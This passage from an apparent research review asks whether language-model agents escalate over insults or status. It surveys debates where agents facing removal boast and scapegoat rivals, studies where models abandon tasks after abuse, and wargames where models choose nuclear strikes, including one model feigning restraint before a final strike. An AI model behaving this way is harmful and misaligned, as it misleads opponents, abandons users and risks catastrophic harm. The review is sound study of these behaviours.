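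Ma and colleagues then added judges who commented after each round. A fair judge, who scored proposals on criteria such as feasibility and gave advice, lowered the over-competition score to 0.71 for essays and 0.55 for research proposals. Factuality in the essays recovered to 0.36, but accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 0.10. When the agents judged each other by voting for the worst proposal, their proposals also became less competitive, but their votes showed more scapegoating, meaning disparaging a rival to save oneself. The scapegoating score for essays rose from 0.08 to 0.42 over three rounds of voting.

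When a biased judge praised one favourite whatever it wrote, the agents became more sycophantic and less incendiary and aggressive, though o3 and Grok 4 also became slightly more boastful. This condition came closest to a slight, since the judge publicly ranked one agent above the rest without good reason. The agents' reaction looks more like deference than wounded pride. But an agent trying to avoid removal has reason to flatter whoever seems to hold power, so their reaction may not have been about rank.

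The comparison with ordinary debate is good evidence that goals and rules drive the behaviour, and much better evidence than three wargames. The models and tasks were the same, and the models hardly competed without the competitive prompt. But the prompt told the agents to win without telling them how. They could have checked their facts, but instead they boasted, used alarmist language and disparaged their rivals. The goal explains why they competed, but not why they used these tactics.

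The boasting and incendiary rhetoric may come from the training text, where people often talk this way when they want to beat a rival in an election or a sales pitch. It may also be a strategy for swaying the evaluator. The fair judge's effect fits that explanation fairly well, because boasting is less useful once the criteria are plain. But it's not clear that the rhetoric worked. Claude Opus 4 was the most incendiary of the four under the threat of removal, yet the agents usually voted it out first, and it won only 4% of the essay debates. Its proposals may just have been weaker. Post-training may also have rewarded confident self-presentation, in which case the boasting would come from neither the game nor human quarrels.

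Some of the aggression may also be milder than it sounds. Under the scoring model's instructions, an answer is aggressive if it presents a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior, and an agent can hardly argue that its own proposal should win without criticizing the others in this way. The rise from 0.14 to 1.17 could therefore include a lot of ordinary criticism and few insults.

The models' own accounts don't help much. Ma and colleagues told each model that it had lost, whatever the real result, and asked what had made it compete too hard. Although all four models had been in the same debates, o3 and Grok 4 mostly blamed the rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 almost always blamed themselves.

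The threat also combined the loss of the contest, of benefits and of a place on the platform, and only the first has much to do with rank. Ma and colleagues could separate these by running one version in which the loser only comes last in a published ranking, and another in which every agent whose work falls below a fixed standard is removed, so that no agent gains from a rival's failure. Boasting and belittling in the first version would be more relevant to the question of status than anything in the original experiment.

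### Separating a goal from an inherited reaction

A goal and an inherited reaction can both affect the same agent. The goal might make it try to win while the training text shapes how it fights, as in the debates. Or each might separately make escalation more likely, in which case a strong goal can hide the reaction's effect.

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, found something like this masking in a simulated town of 25 agents in two groups. They told agents in the prompts that the other group threatened their safety and resources, their values and traditions, both, or neither. In a statistical model of hostile acts per hour, the material threat had a coefficient of 0.33 and the threat to values had one of 0.16. The interaction term was −0.15, so the threat to values increased hostility on its own but added almost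 nothing when there was also a material threat. A researcher who had always included a material threat would have concluded that the threat to values didn't matter. However, the prompts also specified what agents felt, so the experiment partly measures how well a model portrays a threatened person. A threat to traditions is also different from a slight.

The same crossed design would work for goals and slights. Red would either set its own aims or be told to settle the dispute on Red's terms, and Blue's message would either insult Red's standing or be equally hostile without mentioning rank. If only the goal matters, the insult should make no difference in either case. If Red has inherited a sensitivity to slights, the insult should increase escalation at least when Red sets its own aims.

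The half with the assigned goal is less informative than it looks, because an insult can't raise escalation much if nearly every run escalates without it. Suppose an insult raises escalation from 10% of runs to 30% when Red sets its own aims, and from 96% to 98% when Red has orders to win. D, the difference the insult makes, is 20 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second, even if Red is equally sensitive in both. Wargames that nearly always end in nuclear use are therefore poor tests of status sensitivity, whatever causes the escalation.

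A sharper test would give the agent a goal that retaliation defeats. For example, Red's only instruction could be to secure passage for its ships through a strait at the lowest price. Blue offers passage at a good price, with a guarantee that Red can rely on, in a message that calls Red a second-rate power. In the comparison runs, the offer is the same and the message is just as rude but doesn't mention Red's rank. An agent that only pursues its goal would accept both offers. If it turns down the insulting one more often, the goal can't be the reason. If it accepts both equally often, its goal may be driving its behaviour, or post-training may have taught it to let insults pass.

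## The case that trained assistants react less than people do, or differently

An agent may let an insult pass because post-training taught it to. Companies sell assistants to customers who are often tired, confused or rude, so they have good reason to reward patient answers over answering back. GPT-4.1's behavior is consistent with this explanation, since it almost never gave insulted users harmful advice until researchers fine-tuned it on stories about revenge.

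Post-training could also replace the human reaction with another fault. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes two ways a model can lose its composure with a hostile user. It can respond with sarcasm and insults, or it can call itself useless, apologise repeatedly and abandon the task. Training against rudeness would discourage the sarcasm, but it might not reduce the apologies and might even encourage them. The emotional instability of Google's Gemma models suggests that post-training doesn't guarantee calm.

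### Judgement without a body

An older argument for expecting a muted reaction, which doesn't depend on post-training, is Payne's 2021 claim that machines lack the embodied emotions that shape human judgement in war, "for better and for worse". He told the Carnegie Council (2021), an ethics institute, that biological minds had always made the decisions about war, and that machines struggle with strategic questions that call for imagination and empathy, such as how hard an enemy will fight. In *Warbots*, a review of Payne's book *I, Warbot*, Salisbury (2021) concluded that armies should use AI for tactics but not strategy, partly because strategy involves weighing emotion.

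A commander that feels no pride has one less reason to fight, but if it also feels no fear or pity, it has fewer reasons to stop. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, questions whether machines can apply the empathy and caution that good military judgement needs. Heller (2023), in a law journal, replies that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a human soldier who is "impervious to negative emotions", and that no such soldier exists.

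Payne's argument is weaker for language models than for the AI of 2021, because language models could pick up human reactions from text without feeling anything. A lack of emotion also doesn't seem to make them accommodating. In Payne's 2026 tournament of simulated nuclear crises, the models' options included eight concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games, even when it was losing.

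### Staying civil in hostile company

In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026) staged online discussions in which every participant was a language model. They wanted to test automated facilitators, so they needed discussions with conflict. They used six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and started each discussion with comments from real discussions that had turned nasty. They gave each participant a social background, such as an age and an education, and a 30% chance of being a troll. The other participants didn't know who the trolls were. An automated service scored the toxicity of every comment.

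With a basic instruction to behave like humans, the ordinary participants stayed civil however many trolls joined in. When the researchers then told them to respond to toxic comments, toxicity rose even in discussions without trolls, and it rose further as the number of trolls grew. These models could evidently write hostile replies, but they had to be prompted to do so.

Tsirmpas and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason. They didn't test this, because the comparison would need base models, which don't follow instructions well enough to take part. They note that the models in very early simulations of this kind had less developed safety training and produced toxic speech much more readily. That fits their explanation, though older models differ from newer ones in many other ways. The participants also had nothing to gain or lose, so the experiment measured how they wrote,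 not what they would do to a troll.

Unlike people, who can avoid a quarrel online by saying nothing, the models rarely stayed silent. Even when explicitly given that option, they commented 97.3% of the time. Tsirmpas and colleagues attribute this to the models' training as chatbots, which always have to answer.

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is trolled in public, where a humiliation should hurt most. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. In the threads they read closely, Grok rarely confronted people who baited it. It usually made a light remark and changed the subject. One user called it an "unsouled machine", told it to shut up, and asked how a cartoon princess would deal with "jewish subversion". Grok replied that it wasn't there to argue, described the princess's good qualities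 and set the antisemitic premise aside. Plenty of people would have responded less cheerfully to such a plain public slight.

An automated filter flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and none as threats or attacks on someone's identity. Migliarini and colleagues read the flagged replies and found two common causes. Some users had asked Grok to adopt a persona, for instance by requesting a translation with swearing in the style of Snoop Dogg. In other cases Grok copied the user's tone. One user swore at Grok and used a slur while asking why a dead animal's feet twitched in boiling water. Grok's explanation was correct but full of profanity, so the abuse may have changed its tone without stopping it from answering.

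The 0.09% covers replies to ordinary questions as well as replies to abuse, so it doesn't show how often Grok responds to abuse with a toxic reply. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied 777,453 English conversations with chatbots from 2023. They estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9% of their messages, counting insults, threats and attempts to force it to break its rules. If the same share held on X, there would be one toxic reply for every ten abusive messages. The real ratio is unknown, since the two groups of users differ and many toxic replies followed requests for a persona. X may also have removed the worst replies before Migliarini and colleagues could collect them. Estimating D would require comparing Grok's replies to insults with its replies to similar questions asked politely. Migliarini and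 colleagues labeled trolling in the threads, so someone could probably attempt this with their data.

### Politely stopping work

Most of these trolls appeared only briefly, but Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sustained the pressure for five turns in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*. Each conversation began with a harmless request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. The user then became frustrated, insulting and finally abusive, while the task stayed the same. Eight models each had 48 of these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese, and three other models judged the replies.

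By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had said in half of its conversations that it would not continue, without offering any way to resume. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 31%, Qwen3 Max in 27% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 21%. The other four models never did, but they differed in how often they worked on the task. Claude Fable 5 said it was still available in all 48 conversations but did some work on the task in only 7. Claude Opus 4.8 did some work in 8, while GPT-5.5 kept working in 38 and Grok 4.5 in 44.

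A model that stops working leaves the user without help, however polite its wording, so these results count against the idea that assistants just put up with abuse. They don't clearly show a human reaction either. Some developers let their assistants end abusive conversations, so post-training may teach withdrawal. Gemini's typical closing line, "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", sounds more like accepting a dismissal than leaving in anger.

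Guey and colleagues also ran a smaller set of conversations in which the user was frustrated throughout but never insulting. On the tasks the two sets shared, models ended 11 of 96 abusive conversations and 1 of 64 frustrated ones. If ending the conversation counts as escalation, D is about 10 percentage points. The two sets also differ in severity, novelty and wording, so the researchers don't attribute the gap to abuse. Their scoring also left out apologies and retaliatory insults, which would help distinguish a model that blames itself from one that attacks the user.

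Apologising may not calm an angry user. In the 2023 conversations, Zeng and colleagues found that users were more likely to be hostile just after the assistant had apologised, and this held for 20 of 23 models. Yet the models that apologised most received less hostility overall. Assistants often apologise after a mistake, so the mistake, rather than the apology, could be what annoys people.

### Apologies and the next move

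If post-training mainly changes how a model talks, its actions could stay as combative as before. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, compared what models said with what they did in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the standard version, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received none and the other received 10.

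The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in 30 words at most, and gave a reason. Each then saw what the other had decided and chose its next move. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Mistral Large 3 also apologised to opponents that had exploited it. When told only about the last round, it did so in all 30 trials, and both copies then defected every time, even though the apologies look like extreme deference.

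In a second experiment an apology could come with compensation, meaning that the agent took over some of its opponent's penalty points.

| Model | Paid compensation after exploiting its opponent | Both cooperated after that payment | Defected after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 2 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 | 28 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 39 of 60 |
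| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 59 of 60 |

The last column comes closest to measuring retaliation, and it ranges from almost never to almost always. All four models are commercial assistants that have had post-training, and all four write conciliatory messages, so politeness is a poor guide to how a model acts after being exploited. Gemini's games suggest that an apology alone may not restore the victim's cooperation. When the exploiter apologised without paying, it cooperated in all 22 of the next rounds, but its victim defected in 18 of them. When the exploiter paid, its victim cooperated all 8 times. However, the agents chose whether to pay, so something else may explain the difference.

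An agent that defects after a loss may be protecting itself rather than taking revenge. Defecting lowers its own penalty in the next round whatever the opponent does, and an opponent that has just defected may well do so again. Some broken promises also look like confusion, since Claude occasionally proposed that both sides "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was the option to defect. Ufeoshi and colleagues had no human players to compare the models with, and nobody in the game was rude, so the results concern exploitation rather than slights.

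Measured language can accompany outcomes much worse than a lost round. In one of Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on its last move, describing it as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident in the simulation then turned the strike into all-out nuclear war. Anyone scoring the tone of GPT-5.2's messages would have rated it among the calmer players.

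### Patience with users, rivals and superiors

Post-training mostly shows a model how to treat users, so what it learns may not carry over to rival agents. In Ma and colleagues' debates, assistants that rarely belittled one another in ordinary discussion did so freely once the loser faced removal. In Tsirmpas and colleagues' study, models acting as trolls failed to provoke the other models, but those models were playing members of the public and had no task to protect.

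A model's patience with abusive users may carry over to opponents that exploit it. Guey and colleagues and Ufeoshi and colleagues tested three of the same models, which ranked in the same order in both studies. GPT-5.5 was the most patient, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 and then Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 usually kept working for abusive users and nearly always cooperated with an opponent that had exploited it. With only three models, the rankings could easily match by chance. A proper test would send the same insult during the same task, from a user in half of the runs and from a competing agent in the rest.

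Patience can be a response to rank. A clerk who stays calm when a director insults him but gets angry when a trainee says the same thing is sensitive to status. An experiment in which only directors insulted him wouldn't show this. An assistant is in a similar position because it serves the user, so its calm could mean that slights don't affect it or that it treats the user as a superior.

D can't tell these apart, because it counts only escalation. A second measure would count concessions:

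C = P(concession, with slight) − P(concession, without slight)

Suppose a selling agent lowers its price in 20% of negotiations with a courteous buyer and in 45% when the buyer calls it a mere tool. It never retaliates, so D is zero, but C is 25 percentage points. The insult makes the agent much more submissive. To test whether rank is responsible, an experimenter could give the buyer a senior title in some runs and a junior one in others, much as Barkett labelled copies of a model as leader and trainee. If the extra price cuts disappear when a junior buyer delivers the same insult, the agent was deferring to rank. If they continue, it may have learned to placate anyone who sounds angry.

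## Do agents in wargames escalate over standing, or over credibility and goals?

Language models that play national leaders in wargames often write that they must not look weak, and then escalate. The leader being played might be acting from wounded pride, or might want to look strong to make later opponents back down or to win the territory at stake. The model may also simply be repeating its instructions. No wargame so far seems to have been designed to test sensitivity to status, so the evidence has to come from what information the players had, what the rules rewarded and what reasons the models gave.

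### Eight nations, fourteen days

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran the wargame that Elbaum and Panter later adapted. Copies of one model governed eight fictional nations named after colours. On each simulated day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, and GPT-3.5 then described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in three settings. The first had no initial crisis, in the second Orange had just invaded Purple, and in the third Blue had found a cyberattack apparently sponsored by Green.

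They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored an action at level x as 2^x − 4, so a nuclear strike counts as much as fifteen military exercises. Each day's escalation score is the average of the eight nations' totals.

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. With no initial crisis, GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 on the first day to 26.02 on the last, while Claude 2.0's rose only from 2.17 to 4.28. The invasion made little difference to average scores. GPT-3.5 averaged 20.87 without it and 21.88 with it, and GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without it and 11.83 with it. But Orange had invaded only Purple, one of the eight nations, so Purple could have reacted strongly without changing these averages much.

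GPT-4-Base, the only model without post-training, was much more violent than the others. With no initial crisis, nuclear strikes made up about 7% of its actions, compared with 0.2% for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and none for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Picking actions at random would produce about the same rate, since two of the 27 actions are nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base wasn't quite picking at random, because it chose the other violent actions less often than chance would. Its reasons look more like noise than concern for status, although a base model might be expected to show most plainly any such concern absorbed from human text. GPT-4-Base justified one nuclear attack by writing "I just want to have peace in the world", and on other turns it wrote the opening of *Star Wars* or "blahblah" where its plan should have been.

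Rivera and colleagues also wrote status into the nations' descriptions. Orange wants to restore "its stature as a dominant global player", and Pink, which few countries recognise, wants recognition. These status aims don't match the violence very well. Across the models, Blue, Orange, Purple and Red committed most of the severest acts. Pink was rarely as violent, even though recognition is about as close to pure status as any aim in the game, but it may just have been unable to fight.

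When the researchers removed the nations' goals but kept their histories, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no significant change, but they had taken few such actions to begin with. The goals mixed status with territory, trade and security, so it's unclear which of these affected GPT-3.5's behavior.

The models' stated reasons are mixed in the same way. Before a full nuclear attack on Purple, GPT-3.5, playing Red, wrote that the attack would remove Purple's nuclear threat and "establish Red's dominance in the region". That reasoning is partly fear and partly ambition, and Red's description already included the goal of gaining more influence and territory. Rivera and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reason is probably a poor guide to why it made a choice.

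### Simulated players and human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in the same game. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played advisers to the American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games, writing the whole discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then its decisions. On the first move, the teams set rules for using force, including a new AI weapon, against Chinese militia boats near an American carrier group. On the second, after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties on the boats, the teams responded to China's reaction.

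GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were somewhat less likely to stay restrained. After starting with de-escalation, 65% of expert teams turned aggressive on the second move, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The gap between the experts and GPT-4 could be due to chance. Nobody insulted either group, so the comparison concerns how readily they escalate in general.

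Goals also mattered here, though not always as intended. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese boats more often when its briefing included these priorities.

Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist in some runs and as an aggressive sociopath in others, but none of the three models made significantly different choices. This is surprising if models readily take on the traits of an assigned character. But a single model wrote the dialogue for all six players, which may have muted those traits. The researchers describe the discussions as having a "farcical harmony". Character descriptions could have a much larger effect on a model that plays one leader in the first person.

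### Payne's tournament

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, Alpha and Beta. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and both sides' credibility, then forecast its opponent's next action. It then chose an action to announce, called its signal, and an action to take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, without knowing the other's move.

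The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves, and ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital. Payne scored these from −95 to 1000 but showed the models only names and descriptions. After each turn, the side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, though some nuclear threats counted for less. A lead of five points won the game. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could have worked out that escalating further than the opponent gained them territory.

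In 95% of the games, at least one side chose an action scoring 450 or more, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The figure may slightly overstate actual use, because the options at 850 and 950 are threats and preparations, not strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

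GPT-5.2 played very differently in the scenarios that had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

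GPT-5.2's explanations for the change are mostly about losing. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on territory, and the side with more would get everything. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' content. The three scenarios without a deadline are the ones most concerned with standing and credibility. In one, allies are watching whether the leader backs down, and in the other two, a rising power confronts a declining dominant state. The four scenarios with deadlines concern minerals, a feared first strike, the survival of a regime and a strategic territory. GPT-5.2 was far less aggressive when its standing was at stake than when it could lose resources, territory or its government, while Claude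 and Gemini were about equally aggressive in both cases. If status had been the main cause of escalation, I would expect the opposite pattern, although the deadlines could have hidden it.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models, some of them newer than Payne's, in a much simpler game. Each model advised Alpha on one decision in the last of ten rounds, after Touchent had scripted the first nine. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, Beta couldn't retaliate, and the prompt stated that Alpha's leadership expected to win. There was no insult and no leader with a personality. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of each scenario, whether Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta, or going to win anyway. Since the game ended there, a launch couldn't build a reputation for later rounds. An instruction to win and a safe way to do so were apparently enough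 to make GPT-5.2 launch.

They weren't enough for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs when Alpha was losing but never when it was level or ahead. With the sides level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones, although the rules and the goal were the same. Touchent suspects this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons emphasizes victims. If so, the model inherited restraint from its training text. One reason Opus gave for holding back in Japanese, that "a nation that chooses genocide to win is not qualified for victory", sounds like a point of honour.

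### What the assigned leaders explain

Payne made both leaders care how others see them. President Alpha is cautious, intellectual and "image-conscious", and worries about appearing weak. Premier Beta is unpredictable and dramatic, accepts high risks, and has staked his reputation on proving that his state is equal to its rivals. Beta's listed concerns are state prestige, ideology and personal legacy. A model that defends Beta's prestige may therefore just be following its prompt.

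Some of what looks like Gemini's temperament comes from Beta's profile. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it presented its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. But in one game it did so on the first turn, before it had done anything unpredictable, and it described its style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase from the profile.

Payne answers this kind of objection by pointing out that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. That is a good reason to think the leader profiles don't explain the differences between the models, but a weaker reason to rule them out as an explanation of what the models had in common, because every game included the profiles.

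The bold leader doesn't seem to have been the more dangerous one, however. Accidents could happen only after nuclear-level actions, and they affected Alpha on 34 turns and Beta on 12. Payne attributes the difference to Alpha taking more nuclear-level actions. Alpha had the cautious president, but it also had the larger nuclear arsenal, the weaker army and the role of aggressor in every game. These circumstances probably mattered more than either leader's personality, though Alpha's fear of looking weak may have contributed.

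The profiles also did not make escalation inevitable. GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the scenario where allies threaten to defect from a leader who looks weak. The game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons.

### The declining hegemon, line by line

The passages that sound most like a concern with status come from models playing the declining hegemon. In one game between two copies of Claude, the model playing the hegemon explained why it was moving nuclear weapons forward. The table lists each step of that explanation next to the closest text in the prompt.

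| Claude's reasoning | Nearest text in the prompt | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can't afford to appear weak under nuclear pressure | Appearing weak will speed its decline | Credibility or standing |
| Weakness would "signal terminal decline" | Defeat "would signal terminal decline" | Standing or material power |
| Weakness would invite challenges worldwide | Appearing weak will embolden challengers worldwide | Credibility |
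| Its move matches the rival's and shows that it won't be coerced | None | Credibility |
| Its stronger arsenal gives it the advantage if escalation continues | The military balance, shown every turn | Military advantage |
| It must show that challenging the hegemon is too dangerous, whatever the risk | Backing down triggers challenges around the world | Credibility |

Most of these reasons concern credibility, because they are about what other states will do next if the hegemon gives way. The two that could be about standing closely follow the prompt. Claude doesn't mention territory here, and fear appears mainly as something to cause in others, because Claude accepts the danger to itself. It also never complains of contempt or claims that it deserves respect. Claude's stated reason for responding is deterrence, although "hegemon" is a rank and a proud hegemon might resent any challenge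 to it.

In another game, against GPT-5.2, Claude gave territory as its first reason. It was again the declining hegemon, and it was losing on turn 40, the last of the game. It announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy cities. It explained that its territorial and military position was "catastrophic" and that accepting the rival's gains would have "cascade effects globally", an idea that also comes from the prompt. A reputation for resolve was useful only within the story, because the game had no turns left and no other countries. Claude won the game, and because the threat could still win territory under the rules, the wish to win is enough to explain the move.

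The strongest candidate for a status motive may be a passage in which Claude accepts a high risk of escalation because looking like a declining power "would end my personal legacy". A leader's legacy is close to status in the strict sense, since it brings him no later advantage. But personal legacy is one of the three concerns in Beta's profile, so the motive may come from there.

Counting such reasons across all the games wouldn't yet settle the matter. Payne found that Claude referred to credibility 9.2 times per game, Gemini 6.8 times and GPT-5.2 4.1 times, but the models had to assess credibility on every turn and were never asked whether they felt respected. Payne has published the results, so other researchers could search the roughly 780,000 words of reasoning for complaints about disrespect, leaving out phrases that come from the prompts.

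The prompts in Chupilkin's attack-or-wait games contain no leaders, allies or hegemons. In the basic version, 51% of the models' explanations were mainly about keeping a peaceful game going, 28% about avoiding or pre-empting an attack, 5% about trust and signals, and 1% about reasoning backwards from the end of the game. The other 15% were unclear or about something else. Chupilkin had no category for standing, so some explanations about it could be in that 15%, but the published examples are about payoffs and risk. The percentages also underrepresent attackers, because a peaceful game produced ten rounds of explanations, while most games that ended in war lasted only one round.

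### Why refusing to concede is not yet a status motive

Payne suggests two explanations for the models' refusal to concede. Training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as "reputationally catastrophic regardless of material circumstances".

The second explanation is about credibility, though it could be mistaken for a claim about pride. In Payne's scenarios, the catastrophe is that allies defect and rivals attack, so a leader who stands firm to prevent it is protecting a reputation for resolve. A model that overestimates the damage from conceding, and refuses a small concession that would do no harm, may just be applying a sensible rule too widely.

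A simpler explanation is the game's rules. A player who concedes loses territory to any opponent who doesn't concede as much, and players have no way to reach a settlement. Proposing a ceasefire doesn't stop the fighting, and the only concession that ends the game is surrender, which loses it. The scenarios also give every player a strong reason to hold out, since it could otherwise lose its allies, all the minerals or its government. A player interested only in winning would probably avoid all eight concessions too.

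Payne's figures on threats don't separate these explanations either. Giving way after a public threat can look like obedience, so a proud leader might become more stubborn. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. Without the rate for turns that followed no threat, we can't tell whether the threats made opponents more stubborn.

The accidental escalations are more revealing. Only the affected player learned that an escalation was unintended, and Payne prompted it to consider telling its opponent, which could have let both sides step back without either giving in. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no player ever explained one. The models' published reasons are more calculating than the embarrassment that might keep a person quiet. Gemini, for example, planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it really was. It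 was managing what its opponent expected, and doesn't seem to have been much concerned with being respected.

### Humiliation and face-saving exits

No published simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly vary humiliation, prestige or the chance to back down without losing face, and no one seems to have rerun Payne's tournament with later models. The effect of a face-saving exit on language models is therefore unknown.

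Payne's ladder offers one small hint that the models are sensitive to standing. They chose "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to their pre-crisis positions, 45 times, but never chose "Minimal Concession", which involves only symbolic gestures of restraint. Going by the descriptions, the withdrawal gives up more, but its name doesn't suggest yielding. The models may have avoided the word "concession". But they also never chose to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, which is a fairly dignified way out of a crisis. The names, descriptions and order of the options could all have affected these choices.

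An experiment could test whether agents escalate over standing by offering a losing player the same withdrawal on two sets of terms. In one version, both governments issue a joint statement thanking the player for its restraint. In the other, the player must publicly admit that a superior power has beaten it. The territory, the security guarantees and the rival's later behaviour would be identical.

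Even then, a preference for the joint statement wouldn't show a status motive, because dignified terms can also protect a reputation for resolve. If other states don't realise how much the player gave up, they may be less likely to test it later. The experimenter would have to tell the player that everyone watching knows the exact terms and will never deal with it or its allies again. If players still accepted the joint statement more often, a concern with standing would be a much better explanation. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 30% acceptance would take a little under 100 runs of each version, whereas Payne's tournament had 21 games across seven scenarios.

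## Do agents give up gains to punish an insult or hold back a rival?

Games played for points are easier to interpret than wargames because they leave out countries, leaders and military doctrine, and they show exactly how much an agent gives up to retaliate. An agent that gives up points to lower another player's payoff, with nothing to gain from it later, may be punishing an insult, but it may also want to be ahead or object to unfairness. Most experiments with language models vary how unequal a split is or which player is ahead, and do not include insults.

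### Paying to punish an unfair split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a third-party punishment game. In each round, Player 1 divides 30 points with Player 2, who has to accept the result. The split ranges from 15:15 to 20:10 in Player 1's favour. An observer with 10 points can keep them all or give some up to reduce Player 1's payoff to zero. The number required varies from 0 to 9. Player 2 gains nothing from the punishment, and every round involves new players, so punishing earns the observer neither points nor a useful reputation.

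The observers were 1,017 people and 1,017 copies of each of four models. Two of the models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People punished in 35% of rounds, o3-mini in 68%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, DeepSeek-V3 in 82% and GPT-3.5 in 86%. The table gives rates for some of the splits and prices, calculated from the coefficients of Liu and colleagues' statistical model.

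| Observer | 15:15, free | 16:14, free | 16:14, price 5 | 20:10, free | 20:10, price 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 39% | 13% | 84% | 59% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 58% | 100% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 98% | 86% | 99% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 99% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 70% | 83% | 99% | 98% |

The cost of punishing had a large effect on people's choices and a much smaller one on the models'. When punishment cost 9 points, people punished a 20:10 split only 32% of the time, although a point was worth just 0.01 yuan. GPT-3.5 punished the 16:14 split more often when doing so cost more, and it often punished fair splits, so some of its choices look like confusion.

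DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini were evidently reacting to unfairness, not to Player 1 having more. When punishment was free, both models punished nearly every unfair split, but DeepSeek-V3 never punished a fair one and o3-mini did so 1% of the time. If they gave any positive weight to status, they should have punished fair splits too, because Player 1 would otherwise finish with 15 points to the observer's 10. People punished much less overall, but when it was free, they wiped out the points of a fair Player 1 in 20% of cases.

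The sharp jump in punishment between 15:15 and 16:14 may come partly from the instructions, which told the models that an even split may be fair and that no other split is entirely fair. A model that takes this literally would judge 16:14 to be at least slightly unfair, and the prompt calls one of its two options "punish". Each copy also received the age, gender and psychological test scores of a real participant, but these profiles don't explain the high rates. When Liu and colleagues left them out, three of the models punished slightly more often and GPT-3.5 about as often.

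Player 1 does nothing to the observer, so none of this is a reaction to a slight. But the results show that models will give up points to enforce a norm, at least when the points are imaginary. A model that treats courtesy as a norm might likewise give up gains in a negotiation to punish rudeness, without caring about its own rank.

### Reported anger and the choice to punish

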